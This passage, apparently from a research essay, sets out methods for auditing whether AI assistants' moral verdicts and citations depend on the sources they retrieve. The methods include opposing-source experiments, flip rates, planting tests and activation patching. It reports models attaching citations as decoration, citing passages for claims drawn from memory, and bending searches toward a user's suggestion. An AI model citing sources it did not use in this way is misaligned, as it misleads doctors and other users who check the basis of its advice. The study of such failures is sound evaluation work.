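Moral sources are easy to misread in four ways that the audits above did not count separately. With small additions, the labels that Xu and colleagues used can cover these misreadings. A claim is "clear" if the source supports it directly, "vague" if the source supports it only in broader terms, "ambiguous" if the cited sources conflict, "incorrect" if a source contradicts it, and "omitted" if no source addresses it. "Clear" and "vague" both count as support.

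An assistant can misstate a source by presenting a permission as a requirement. The AMA's guidelines allow a physician to delay disclosure if the physician follows a definite plan. An assistant might cite them to support the claim that "the code requires doctors to wait until the family is ready". A lenient grader may accept this because the claim and the source share a topic and most of their vocabulary. The grader should compare the words of obligation, such as "may", "should" and "must", and mark the claim "incorrect" if it turns an option into a duty. "Vague" would be too lenient because it counts as support, and the error changes what the doctor thinks she must do.

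**The sentence credits an author with a view they only discuss.** Philosophers often set out positions at length before rejecting or replacing them. Hills reports Hopkins's suggestion that people need a right to a moral belief, but her own account rests on moral understanding. A grader given only the passage about Hopkins could mark "Hills argues that people need a right to their moral beliefs" as supported, so the grader has to read far enough to learn who holds the position. "Hills discusses the suggestion" is "clear", while "Hills argues" is "incorrect", even if the suggestion is true.

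**A finding is cited for an "ought".** Suppose a survey finds that most patients want to know a serious diagnosis, and the assistant cites it for "so she should be told". The grader should split the sentence and mark the finding "clear" and the "ought" "omitted", because a survey of patients' wishes doesn't establish what doctors owe them. The inference may still be reasonable, but it needs a further premise, such as that doctors should follow patients' likely wishes. The answer should either cite a source for that premise or present it as its own. If the paper also recommends disclosure, the answer can cite it for that recommendation, but not as a finding.

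An answer may cite one side's position as if it were a consensus. The AMA's code supports "the AMA considers this unacceptable", but "medical ethicists agree that she should be told" needs a survey of ethicists or a review of the literature. The grader should mark the claim of agreement "omitted", or "incorrect" if another retrieved document shows serious disagreement. The grader therefore needs the full set of retrieved documents, not just the cited source.

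The closest measurement comes from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who put 168 debate questions to their nine tools and counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained points both for and against. Among the deep research modes, the share of one-sided answers ran from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. Many of the questions leaned one way, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, so the slant of the questions may partly explain the results. Every citation in a one-sided answer can still be accurate, so balance needs its own mark for the answer as a whole.

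### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the assistant corrects the sentence about the family's agreement and cites the code to support a carefully worded verdict. Precision and recall would both be 100%. But the model may still have written every sentence from memory before software attached the code as a source, in which case the citations would be decoration.

Developers can raise these scores without changing how the model reaches its answers. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes software that checks a finished answer's citations against the retrieved articles and corrects them. The software improved the tested system's overall accuracy measures by a relative 15.46%.

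The health audit gives some reason to think that citations may be decorative. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well a summary's citations supported it and how well it met physicians' standards for accuracy and completeness. Summaries with no citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% against 39.2% of available points). Perhaps Gemini, the model behind the summaries, answered mostly from its training, or found citations to match what it had already written. The web pages may also have been out of date. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, because that would require comparing the summaries with Gemini's answers to the same questions without retrieval.

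## Testing whether the verdict depends on the retrieved sources

An auditor who controls the model's input can compare its answers with and without retrieved sources, and can change what those sources recommend. The main experiment runs each question under four conditions, or arms, which differ only in the accompanying document.

| Arm | What the model receives with the diagnosis question | Purpose |
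|---|---|---|
| No source | Nothing further | To find the trained-in view |
| Irrelevant text | A passage of equal length about storing medical records | To measure the effect of adding any text |
| Agreeing source | A hospital procedure telling doctors to inform the patient | To see how the model cites a source it agrees with |
| Opposing source | The same procedure, edited to tell doctors to follow the family's request | To see whether the source's content can change the verdict |

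The auditor runs the no-source arm first, because they can't pick an opposing source without knowing the model's trained-in view. One run is not enough to identify that view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) ran each dilemma three times, took the most common verdict as the reference, and dropped the few dilemmas on which all three runs differed.

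Research on factual question answering offers a good precedent for choosing the irrelevant text. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) chose on-topic passages that contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one under study, and kept them within 10% of the length of the passages that contained the answer. Neutral passages are harder to find in ethics. A text about hospital visiting hours may suggest that families' wishes count for a lot, so the auditor should ask a few readers which verdict, if any, the passage favours.

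The two versions of the procedure should differ in as few words as possible and have the same title and institution, since a name alone may affect the verdict. An edited AMA code would be a weaker test than an invented procedure, because a model that learned the real code in training may treat the edit as a mistake.

Only the arm with an opposing source can show whether the source changes the verdict. When the source agrees with the verdict the model would reach anyway, the verdict is the same whether the model follows the source or ignores it.

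Even in that arm, the source may add nothing new. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked three leading models to list what a good analysis of each of 100 dilemmas should consider. Without sources, the models' lists covered 84–89% of the content of lists written by philosophers. A model may therefore already have considered the family's fears before it reads a procedure that repeats them.

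### Flip rate and attributable rate

The flip rate of an arm is the share of questions on which its verdict differs from the reference verdict. Some verdicts change for no good reason, so the auditor subtracts the flip rate of the irrelevant-text arm:

**Attributable rate = flip rate with the opposing source − flip rate with irrelevant text**

If the opposing source changes the verdict on 30% of questions and irrelevant text changes it on 12%, the attributable rate is 18 percentage points.

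The auditor has to compare verdicts question by question, because averages can hide changes that cancel out. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the correct answer, with and without a reminder of a wrong answer the same model had given earlier. With the reminder stated confidently, Qwen3.5 lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, so its accuracy stayed the same even though 20 of its 285 answers had switched between right and wrong. Each condition ran only once, so these switches may be ordinary variation. Another model, Nemotron, lost 102 correct answers and gained 18, so its accuracy fell by 16.1 points.

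A model can also abandon its verdict without adopting the opposite one. When a user insisted on the earlier wrong answer, the model gpt-oss no longer answered correctly in 67 cases that it had otherwise got right. It declined to answer in 34 of those cases and adopted the user's answer in only 19. On the diagnosis question, the equivalent of declining is "it depends on the family". An auditor who forces every reply into "tell" or "withhold" will miss or misclassify this outcome, so it needs its own category.

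### How much moral verdicts move without new evidence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how often moral verdicts change when nothing morally important has changed. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to assign blame. Then they altered the posts or the instructions.

| What changed | Verdicts affected, average of four models |
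|---|---|
| Nothing (share of posts on which three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short cue meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice in place of fixed labels | 55.0% |

The 55% figure depends partly on how the advice was classified. A second model converted the free-form advice into verdicts, and even human annotators agreed on these verdicts only 66% of the time.

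Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of trivial edits fall largely within the models' normal variation. That is probably too generous, because the table's first row measures unchanged posts differently from edited ones. An unchanged post is counted if any of three runs disagrees, while an edited post is run once and compared with a majority verdict. On a two-way choice, a new run departs from the majority of three between one-third and two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Measured the same way as the edited posts, normal variation would be about 3–6%, and the rate for trivial edits would exceed it. Even without this adjustment, GPT-4.1's rate for trivial edits (7.3%) was well above its figure for unchanged posts (3.9%). An auditor can avoid this problem by computing the control rate in the same way as the flip rate.

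Moving the instructions changed between 11% of verdicts (Claude 3.7) and 39% (GPT-4.1). Adding a document often changes the prompt in similar ways, for example by introducing an instruction to answer from the text below. In the four-arm design, the irrelevant-text arm is a better baseline than the no-source arm because it has the same layout as the opposing arm.

The mix of questions also affects the result. When a model had first found nobody at fault, its verdict flipped in 54.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. In one post, the narrator tried to steer his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. After an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A test set full of such cases will produce high flip rates in every arm,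 so the auditor should report settled and contested questions separately.

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may give more consistent verdicts. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering, verdicts still changed 19.4% of the time. An auditor has to measure the noise in the system under test rather than use a figure from this study.

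### Shifts too small to flip a verdict

A source can weaken the support for a verdict without overturning it. Some systems report the probability of each possible next word, which lets an auditor measure this. The auditor asks for a one-letter answer, A for telling the patient and B for withholding, and computes:

**Support for telling = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))**

Suppose the opposing procedure lowers this figure from 0.95 to 0.70. The verdict is still "tell", so the flip rate doesn't change, but the odds fall from 19:1 to about 2.3:1. Odds also make small changes in the agreeing arm easier to see. A rise from 0.97 to 0.99 looks negligible, but it triples the odds, from about 32:1 to 99:1.

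Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed short texts irrelevant to the moral question, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before a choice between following and breaking a common moral rule. They ran every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. An auditor should do the same, because models can favour an option for its position.

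In clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts lowered the small model Llama-3.2-3B's support for the rule-following action by more than 30 points compared with no text. Compared with neutral text, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any text, and an auditor who didn't also test irrelevant text would have attributed it to the content. GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of them.

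The irrelevant passage should match the opposing source in tone as well as length, because a source that describes a patient's despair, for example, could change the verdict through its mood alone.

*Search From the Start*, by Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), applied a similar measure to three of the four arms, though on facts. For 1,000 facts from training documents, it compared a model's preference for the true value with its preference for a false one, such as 1879 and 1889 for Einstein's year of birth. The model had no evidence, evidence for the true value, or the same evidence edited to support the false one. Both kinds of evidence shifted preferences more in models that had learned to search during their initial training than in comparable models that had not. The models were small, with at most 3.3 billion parameters, but the result suggests that dependence on sources varies with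 training. An audit of one assistant is therefore weak evidence about another, or about the same assistant after an update.

Many commercial systems don't report probabilities, and when a model reasons before answering, its reasoning has largely determined the letter by the time the model writes it. In both cases the auditor can run the question many times and count verdicts. A forced choice may differ from the advice the model would give freely, so some runs should use the wording that real users see.

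### When the verdict stays and the citation stays too

The opposing arm also tests the citation. The auditor records what happens to the verdict and how the answer treats the source.

| Verdict | Treatment of the opposing source | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the source's position | Cited for the new verdict | The content probably tipped the verdict, if irrelevant text rarely does the same |
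| Becomes "it depends" | Cited for one side | The source weakened the verdict |
| Stays the same | Described as disagreeing, with a reply | The verdict does not rest on the source, and the answer is open about that |
| Stays the same | Not mentioned | The source had no visible effect |
| Stays the same | Cited as support | The citation is decoration |

The last outcome is the most revealing. Checking the citation against the source would catch the error here, because the procedure contradicts the verdict. But an assistant that cites an opposing procedure as support will also cite an agreeing one, and then every citation will pass the check.

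The model could also make this error by reading the procedure carelessly. To check, the auditor can ask it in a fresh conversation what the procedure requires. If it answers correctly, misreading becomes a less likely explanation.

### An experiment with retrieved moral rules

In *IREA*, the closest published experiment to this design, Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) retrieved moral rules of thumb and gave them to models judging everyday stories. One set of 1,466 stories came from Scruples, a collection of real-life dilemmas with verdicts from an online community. Scruples does not include rules, so Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one for each story. The judging model had to reply "Right" or "Wrong", and accuracy means agreement with the community's verdicts.

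| Rules given to the judging model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| The rule written for that story | 79.0% | 86.2% |
| The best match their method found among all those rules | 67.9% | 71.8% |
| One rule from an independent collection | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Ten rules from the independent collection | 65.9% | 72.0% |

The rules changed the verdicts. Qwen's gain of 21 points means that at least 311 of its 1,466 verdicts changed, and more if some went from right to wrong. The models ran at a setting that removes most random variation, so chance can't explain a change of that size.

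It is much less clear whether the rules improved the models' moral judgment. Haiku wrote each rule from the story the model then had to judge, and may have built its own verdict into the rule. In one story, the narrator's girlfriend has distrusted him for years. The rule was to end a relationship with a partner who "consistently refuses to trust you despite your faithful behavior and honesty", which nearly decides the case. A model that follows this rule depends on its source, but an ethics code seldom fits a case so closely.

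The independent collection is a more realistic test. It held 2,000 rules drawn from a different set of posts, and Han and colleagues' method picked the closest matches. Adding one rule lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 4.4 points, which means at least 64 verdicts changed, while adding ten raised it by 1.3 points. The drop could come from following ill-fitting rules or from the distraction of extra text, and we can't tell which without an arm that adds irrelevant text. The small gain with ten rules could also be the net result of many changes in both directions.

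Han and colleagues also describe individual failures. In one, the narrator wants to wait before marrying, and the model receives a rule that recommends taking time to build a relationship before such commitments. It still judges the narrator wrong. The prompt did not ask for citations, but a system that cited this rule would have contradicted its own verdict. In another case, the narrator secretly reads a partner's messages, and the model receives a rule about leaving a partner who violates *your* privacy. It judges the narrator right. Han and colleagues blame the misleading rule, though the model might have given the same verdict without it.

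The study did not test the models with opposing rules. This would be fairly easy to do by reversing each of the 1,466 rules and running the models again. The judging models also date from 2024, and Han and colleagues suggest that models with better judgment gain less from retrieved rules. The 21-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a current assistant would follow an ethics code.

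### Removing evidence from a moral judgment

Another way to test dependence is to remove what the answer is supposedly based on. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this with models that judge a picture and a written action together. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The written action sounds risky, but the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral.

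The models rated each action from 1 to 5 and explained the rating. A second model then judged whether the explanation depended on the text, the picture or both. Park and colleagues replaced that evidence with a grey patch or a placeholder sentence, asked the models to rate the action again, and counted how often the rating changed by at least one point.

When a model's explanation presented the picture as decisive, removing the picture changed the rating in only 31–44% of cases, depending on the model. When the explanation presented the text as decisive, removing the text changed the rating in 49–66% of cases. Park and colleagues conclude from this gap that verdicts depend more on text than on pictures. But the comparison is uneven because the text contains the action being judged, so removing it removes most of the question.

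The lower figures may still overstate the pictures' influence, because some ratings would have changed on a rerun with identical inputs and Park and colleagues don't subtract a control rate. Even when the explanation relied on things that were not in the picture, removing the picture changed the rating in 22–43% of cases. Some of those changes probably occurred because replacing a picture with a grey patch disrupted the model. Park and colleagues accept that such replacements can disturb a model, and they describe their test as a measure of sensitivity to inputs, not of what the model relies on internally.

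The same method can be used to test citations, though these percentages don't carry over because a picture is not a retrieved document. The auditor can replace the cited procedure with neutral text of the same length and check whether the verdict changes. This test works best on questions where verdicts have already shifted somewhat in the opposing arm.

### Systems that write their own searches

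The four-arm experiment can't detect whether an assistant's own searches find only pages that agree with its verdict, because the auditor chooses the documents. An assistant with this problem could change its verdict every time an auditor gives it an opposing source, yet never retrieve one in normal use.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds and knew which documents in them supported the right answer and which supported a wrong one. Models searched these worlds to answer questions such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In some runs, the user also said they believed a particular wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the model's searches returned any document against the wrong answer, whether the model opened one, and whether it answered correctly.

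| Model | Fall in finding counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 points | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

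The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Qwen often found it but did not open it, while GLM and Haiku usually opened it and still lost accuracy. A doctor reading the final answer could not tell these failures apart, but each needs a different remedy.

The search tool may explain part of the GPT result. It matched keywords, so a query that repeated the user's suggested name would return documents containing that name, whatever the model's reason for repeating it. The worlds were also fictional, so the models had no view of their own. When Xiao and Yu asked models to state a first guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent than with a user's suggestion. A moral view learned in training is firmer than a guess about an invented author, so it could affect searching more.

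Pagadala and colleagues came closer to that situation by reminding two search agents of their own earlier wrong answers. The reminder raised the rate at which the agents repeated those answers from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, but it did not detectably change which pages they retrieved. One-sided searching is therefore common in some systems and hard to find in others, so an auditor has to check the search log.

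*Lost in the Maze*, a 2025 paper on long searches, includes a prompt that the auditor could adapt. The prompt gives a model the question, the correct answer and the list of queries, and has it judge whether the searches kept pursuing the same wrong answer. The threshold is "more than half" of the searches in one place and "half or more" in another, so anyone reusing the prompt should pick one. Moral questions have no agreed correct answer, so the auditor would instead ask whether most searches pursued the same verdict.

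For the diagnosis question, the log can be tested in several steps:

1. **Label the queries.** Someone who has not seen the answer marks each query as favouring disclosure, favouring withholding, or neutral. "Physician duty to disclose diagnosis" leans one way, while "family asks doctor not to tell patient" describes the situation.
2. **Run the queries on a balanced collection.** The auditor assembles equal numbers of documents for and against disclosure, written in similar vocabulary, and counts which side the queries return. Similar vocabulary reduces the keyword problem in Xiao and Yu's experiment.
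3. **Suggest each verdict in turn.** The auditor asks the question plainly, then with "I think she should be told, but can you check?", then with the opposite suggestion. If the queries lean whichever way the user does, the expected verdict is shaping the search.
4. **Swap the documents.** The auditor gives the pages found under each suggestion to fresh runs that contain no suggestion. If the verdict follows the pages, the slant in the search has reached the answer.

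The order of search results can also affect a model's answer. Xiao and Yu showed models the same first page of results with either the right or the wrong document on top. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models measurably more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had almost no detectable effect. An audit that gives the model documents directly can therefore miss a weakness that appears when the model has to search and choose what to open.

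One remedy is to instruct the model to look for evidence against its leading answer. In Xiao and Yu's exploratory tests, this raised Qwen's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM's by 30.1, but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often. After adding such an instruction, the auditor should check the verdicts again, since a model can search more evenly without taking the other side into account in its answer.

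## Testing whether the citation points to the source that was used

An assistant can base its verdict on one retrieved document and cite another. Suppose it changes its verdict from "withhold" to "she should be told" because of a hospital procedure, but cites the AMA's code, which it also retrieved. It would pass a test that tracks only the verdict, because the verdict does depend on the documents. But a doctor who wanted to check the basis of the advice would open the wrong document.

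In the planting test for this fault, a researcher copies a few words of the model's answer into a document the model had not cited, asks the question again and checks whether the citation moves to that document. All the results below come from factual questions, so the test needs some changes before an auditor can use it on moral text.

### How the planting test works

Khan and Bhuyan asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and gave it five passages. Their version of the test has three steps:

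1. The model answers and ends each sentence with exactly one citation. It wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger, which says so.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words of that sentence to the end of a passage the model did not cite. Here they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
3. The model answers again under the same prompt. The researchers find the new sentence that shares the most words with the old one and check which passage it cites.

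The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages and still supported the sentence. The cartoon summary never mentions the film, and the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role. The citation therefore seems to depend on which passage shares wording with the answer rather than on which one supplied the information.

The test used the four consecutive words with the most characters. This fixed rule stops researchers from picking whichever phrase gives the result they want.

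### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took the questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Command R+ marks the exact words each citation covers, usually a short phrase, so the researchers planted those words.

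One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage along with its two original sources.

| Document that received the words | Cases | Cases where the same statement reappeared | Of those, cases where the model cited the doctored document |
|---|---|---|---|
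| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out cases where the statement did not reappear, because those cases had no matching citation to compare. Counting them as unmoved would lower the three figures to 9%, 39% and 35%.

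Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It doesn't measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* case, the model kept its two original sources and may well have used them.

The researchers also checked whether the doctored documents could have supplied the answers. In each case where the model had cited a doctored document, they gave it that document alone. When the document was one the model had originally judged relevant but not cited, the model reproduced the statement in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it received its original sources. Most of the doctored documents therefore probably did not contain the claim. The check is rough, though, because even with its original sources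 the model failed to reproduce the statement in most cases.

### Adding a control run

Some models might have cited the doctored passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate:

**Attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them**

When the researchers added the words to a retrieved passage that the model did not cite, removing them restored the original input exactly. The model ran at a setting that gives the same output for the same input, so the control rate is zero almost by definition. When the researchers replaced a passage with one from a different question, the unfamiliar passage might have attracted citations by itself, but they found this in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

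The control mattered most when the researchers planted the words in a passage the model had already cited for another sentence. They first counted any citation to that passage, anywhere in the new answer, and got rates of 79–90%. But the control rate was 100%, because they had selected these passages for being cited in the original answer. Planting the words had therefore lowered the citation rate by 10 to 21 percentage points.

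When they counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the attributable rate was 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement, so this selection problem doesn't explain the 55% they found in their similar condition.

The main results use retrieved passages that the model did not cite. The table shows attributable rates for the base model and for three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

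| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets draw on Wikipedia. Across them, the base model's rate is 145 in 1,123, or about one in eight, slightly below the "one in seven" that Khan and Bhuyan report. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences lowers its rate. The rate varies so much between factual collections that none of these figures can serve as an estimate for ethics codes and philosophy articles.

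The three agents learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. None of them cited detectably better than the base model. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points, but a smaller improvement remains possible. The only clear difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, where its rate was 3.0 points higher than the base model's.

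One would expect this from the rewards, since an agent that answered correctly lost nothing by citing the wrong passage. But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers switched off the agents' own searching and gave them five fixed passages, in a format unlike the one used in their training. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two rates cover somewhat different questions.

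### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures come from Natural Questions, and both concern passages that the model had retrieved and not cited. It is tempting to conclude that the small model cites more faithfully, or that the control removed most of the effect. But the control subtracts nothing in this condition, and the experiments differ in several other ways:

- Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, and on average cited three. It could add the doctored document and keep the rest, whereas Qwen had to give up its original source.
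- Wallat and colleagues dropped cases where the statement did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case.
- Command R+ had itself judged the uncited documents relevant. Qwen's uncited passages were simply the others that the search returned.
- The words planted for Command R+ were the phrases it had cited, such as a full name. Those planted for Qwen could break off in the middle of a phrase.

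The number of citations allowed probably matters most, but neither study varied it separately.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the doctored passage may be following the prompt, which told it to answer using only the numbered passages and to cite one in each sentence. After planting, the doctored passage does contain some of the answer's words. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It is weak in the Joker case, where the fragment doesn't state the answer and a much better source was available, but stronger when the planted words make a complete claim.

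Even if the rival explanation is right, the citation shows only that certain words appear in a passage. Citing on that basis may be reasonable, but it gives no evidence about what the answer is based on.

The test measures how easily surface wording can redirect a citation. It doesn't prove whether the original citation was faithful, because a post-rationalized citation can stay in place, and a citation can move even if the model used the Ledger article the first time.

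Changing the fact itself avoids the rival explanation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If passages about the 2016 Olympics now give the year as 2029, a model that answers "2029" has followed them, and one that answers "2016" has probably used its memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages.

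The result depended on how far the researchers moved the year. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% for a shift of two to five years and 17.6% for a shift of 120 to 200 years. A model may process a passage but reject its date as implausible, which is different from ignoring the passage. About a quarter of this model's answers included the false year along with an objection that the source looked wrong. An auditor who edits a hospital procedure should likewise keep the new instruction believable.

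At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, where models could still read the true year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. An auditor editing an ethics code would likewise need to change any heading that reveals the original rule.

They also found that four entailment classifiers did no better than chance at picking out the claims from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalization, but the classifiers can't have failed because the sources agreed with the claims, since they had removed the true value from every passage. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the value it stated. A careful reader could have caught the contradiction that the classifiers missed, but only because the passages had been edited. The original passages would have agreed with the claims.

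The best detection method compared the model's word probabilities with and without the documents. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it identified the one from memory about 79% of the time. That was too inaccurate to be useful, since more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms. The method detects what a model has memorised, but a model can memorise a fact and still take its answer from the passage. For example, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without documents for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage on 191 of them.

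### Tracing the citation inside the model

With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for the process that produces the citation. Van Dort and Heuss did this for the Uganda question with activation patching, which here meant copying activations between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents. Activations are the lists of numbers each layer of a model computes for every word or part of a word. If a copied activation moves the output towards that of the run it came from, it carried information that affected the output.

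The researchers measured this with the model's scores for an opening citation bracket and for a full stop:

**Effect of a patch = (patched gap − irrelevant gap) ÷ (relevant gap − irrelevant gap)**

Each gap is the bracket's score minus the full stop's. Suppose the gap is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises the −2 to 1, its effect is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the tendency to cite.

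The researchers also copied activations in the opposite direction to see which parts the model needed to cite. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, played a large part. Copying a single helpful component into the irrelevant run typically restored only 10–30% of the tendency to cite, but disrupting one head in layer 15 of the relevant run removed more than 60%. Citing therefore seems to require several conditions at once, so removing one can have a larger effect than supplying one.

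To confirm that these components controlled citing, van Dort and Heuss strengthened or weakened them. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. This adjusts how readily the model cites but doesn't make its citations faithful. When the researchers turned the components up across the whole question set, the model cited relevant documents more often, but also slightly more irrelevant ones.

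Their design made shallow name matching a likely finding, because the irrelevant document had the same sentence pattern as the relevant one and differed mainly in its names, so matching names was enough to tell them apart. A document about Uganda that omitted its capital would have been a harder test. They also report late-layer effects clustered around the answer word, which makes it less clear that the answer has little influence on the citation. Their account fits the planting results, though they traced it with only one document at a time.

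### Planting a moral principle

Unlike the fragment about Heath Ledger, a short moral phrase often makes a claim. "Patients have a right to know their diagnosis" is a complete principle, even in an article about storing medical records. A model that cites the article for that principle is arguably correct, because the article states it. But the article gives no argument for the principle, so the auditor should also check the model's citation for the reason behind it.

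Suppose the assistant writes "Patients have a right to know their diagnosis. Without it, they cannot plan the time they have left." It cites an ethics article that argues for both claims. The auditor leaves that article in place and adds different words to the article on medical records.

| Words added to the article on records | What it suggests if the citation moves there |
|---|---|
| None | Citations vary between runs |
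| An unrelated sentence of similar length | Any odd addition can attract the citation |
| "right to know their diagnosis" | The model is matching words, since the fragment makes no claim |
| "Patients have a right to know their diagnosis." | For the principle, the model may be obeying the instruction to cite the text; for the reason, the citation is wrong |
| "People who are ill are entitled to hear what is wrong with them." | The model is responding to the meaning as well as the wording |
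| "It is a mistake to think that patients have a right to know their diagnosis." | The model is matching words and has missed the rejection |

Comparing the copied principle with the paraphrase helps to test the rival explanation. A model obeying the instruction should cite the paraphrase almost as often as the copy, while a model matching words should cite the copy much more often. Suppose the citation for the principle moves in 34 of 200 cases with the copy, 14 with the paraphrase and 4 with the unrelated sentence. Subtracting the 4 cases leaves attributable rates of 15% for the copy and 5% for the paraphrase, and the ten-point difference comes from the wording.

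Both articles should come from the same journal or journals of similar standing. Otherwise, the model may choose between them by reputation. The auditor should vary where the new words go. Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of the passage, so their results include any effect of that position. Most commercial assistants' answers vary between runs, so the control rate will not be zero.

Matching old sentences to new ones is riskier with moral answers. Khan and Bhuyan matched two sentences if they shared at least 30% of their combined distinct words. "She should be told her diagnosis" and "She should not be told her diagnosis" share six of seven words, so software would treat them as the same claim. A person should confirm that the verdict is unchanged before counting a moved citation.

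Claims about a particular document give the clearest results. For example, only the AMA's code or a reliable report of it can support the claim "The AMA's code calls withholding information unacceptable." If planting those words in the article on records makes the model cite that article instead, it has cited the wrong source, even if it was following the prompt. However, such claims test how well the model reports rules and show little about the basis of its own moral verdicts.

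### Training models to cite faithfully

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training. The software would plant words from the model's answer in a passage it had not cited, ask the question again, and lower the reward if the model switched its citation to that passage. This needs no human grader, but they have not tried it. A model could learn to avoid passages with out-of-place words at the end without citing more faithfully in other cases. With moral text, the penalty could also teach the model to ignore a short but genuine statement of principle. Developers would need to test the trained model with kinds of planting that were not used in training.

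Another approach trains the model to state what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, had models end each answer with a line naming the information they relied on, or "none". To find the correct label, the researchers removed the information and asked the question four more times. If the model had first given the answer the information pointed to, but repeated that answer at most once after the removal, they labelled the information influential. If the model gave the same answer at least three times, the correct label was "none". They dropped the cases in between, then trained each model on its own answers with only the last line corrected.

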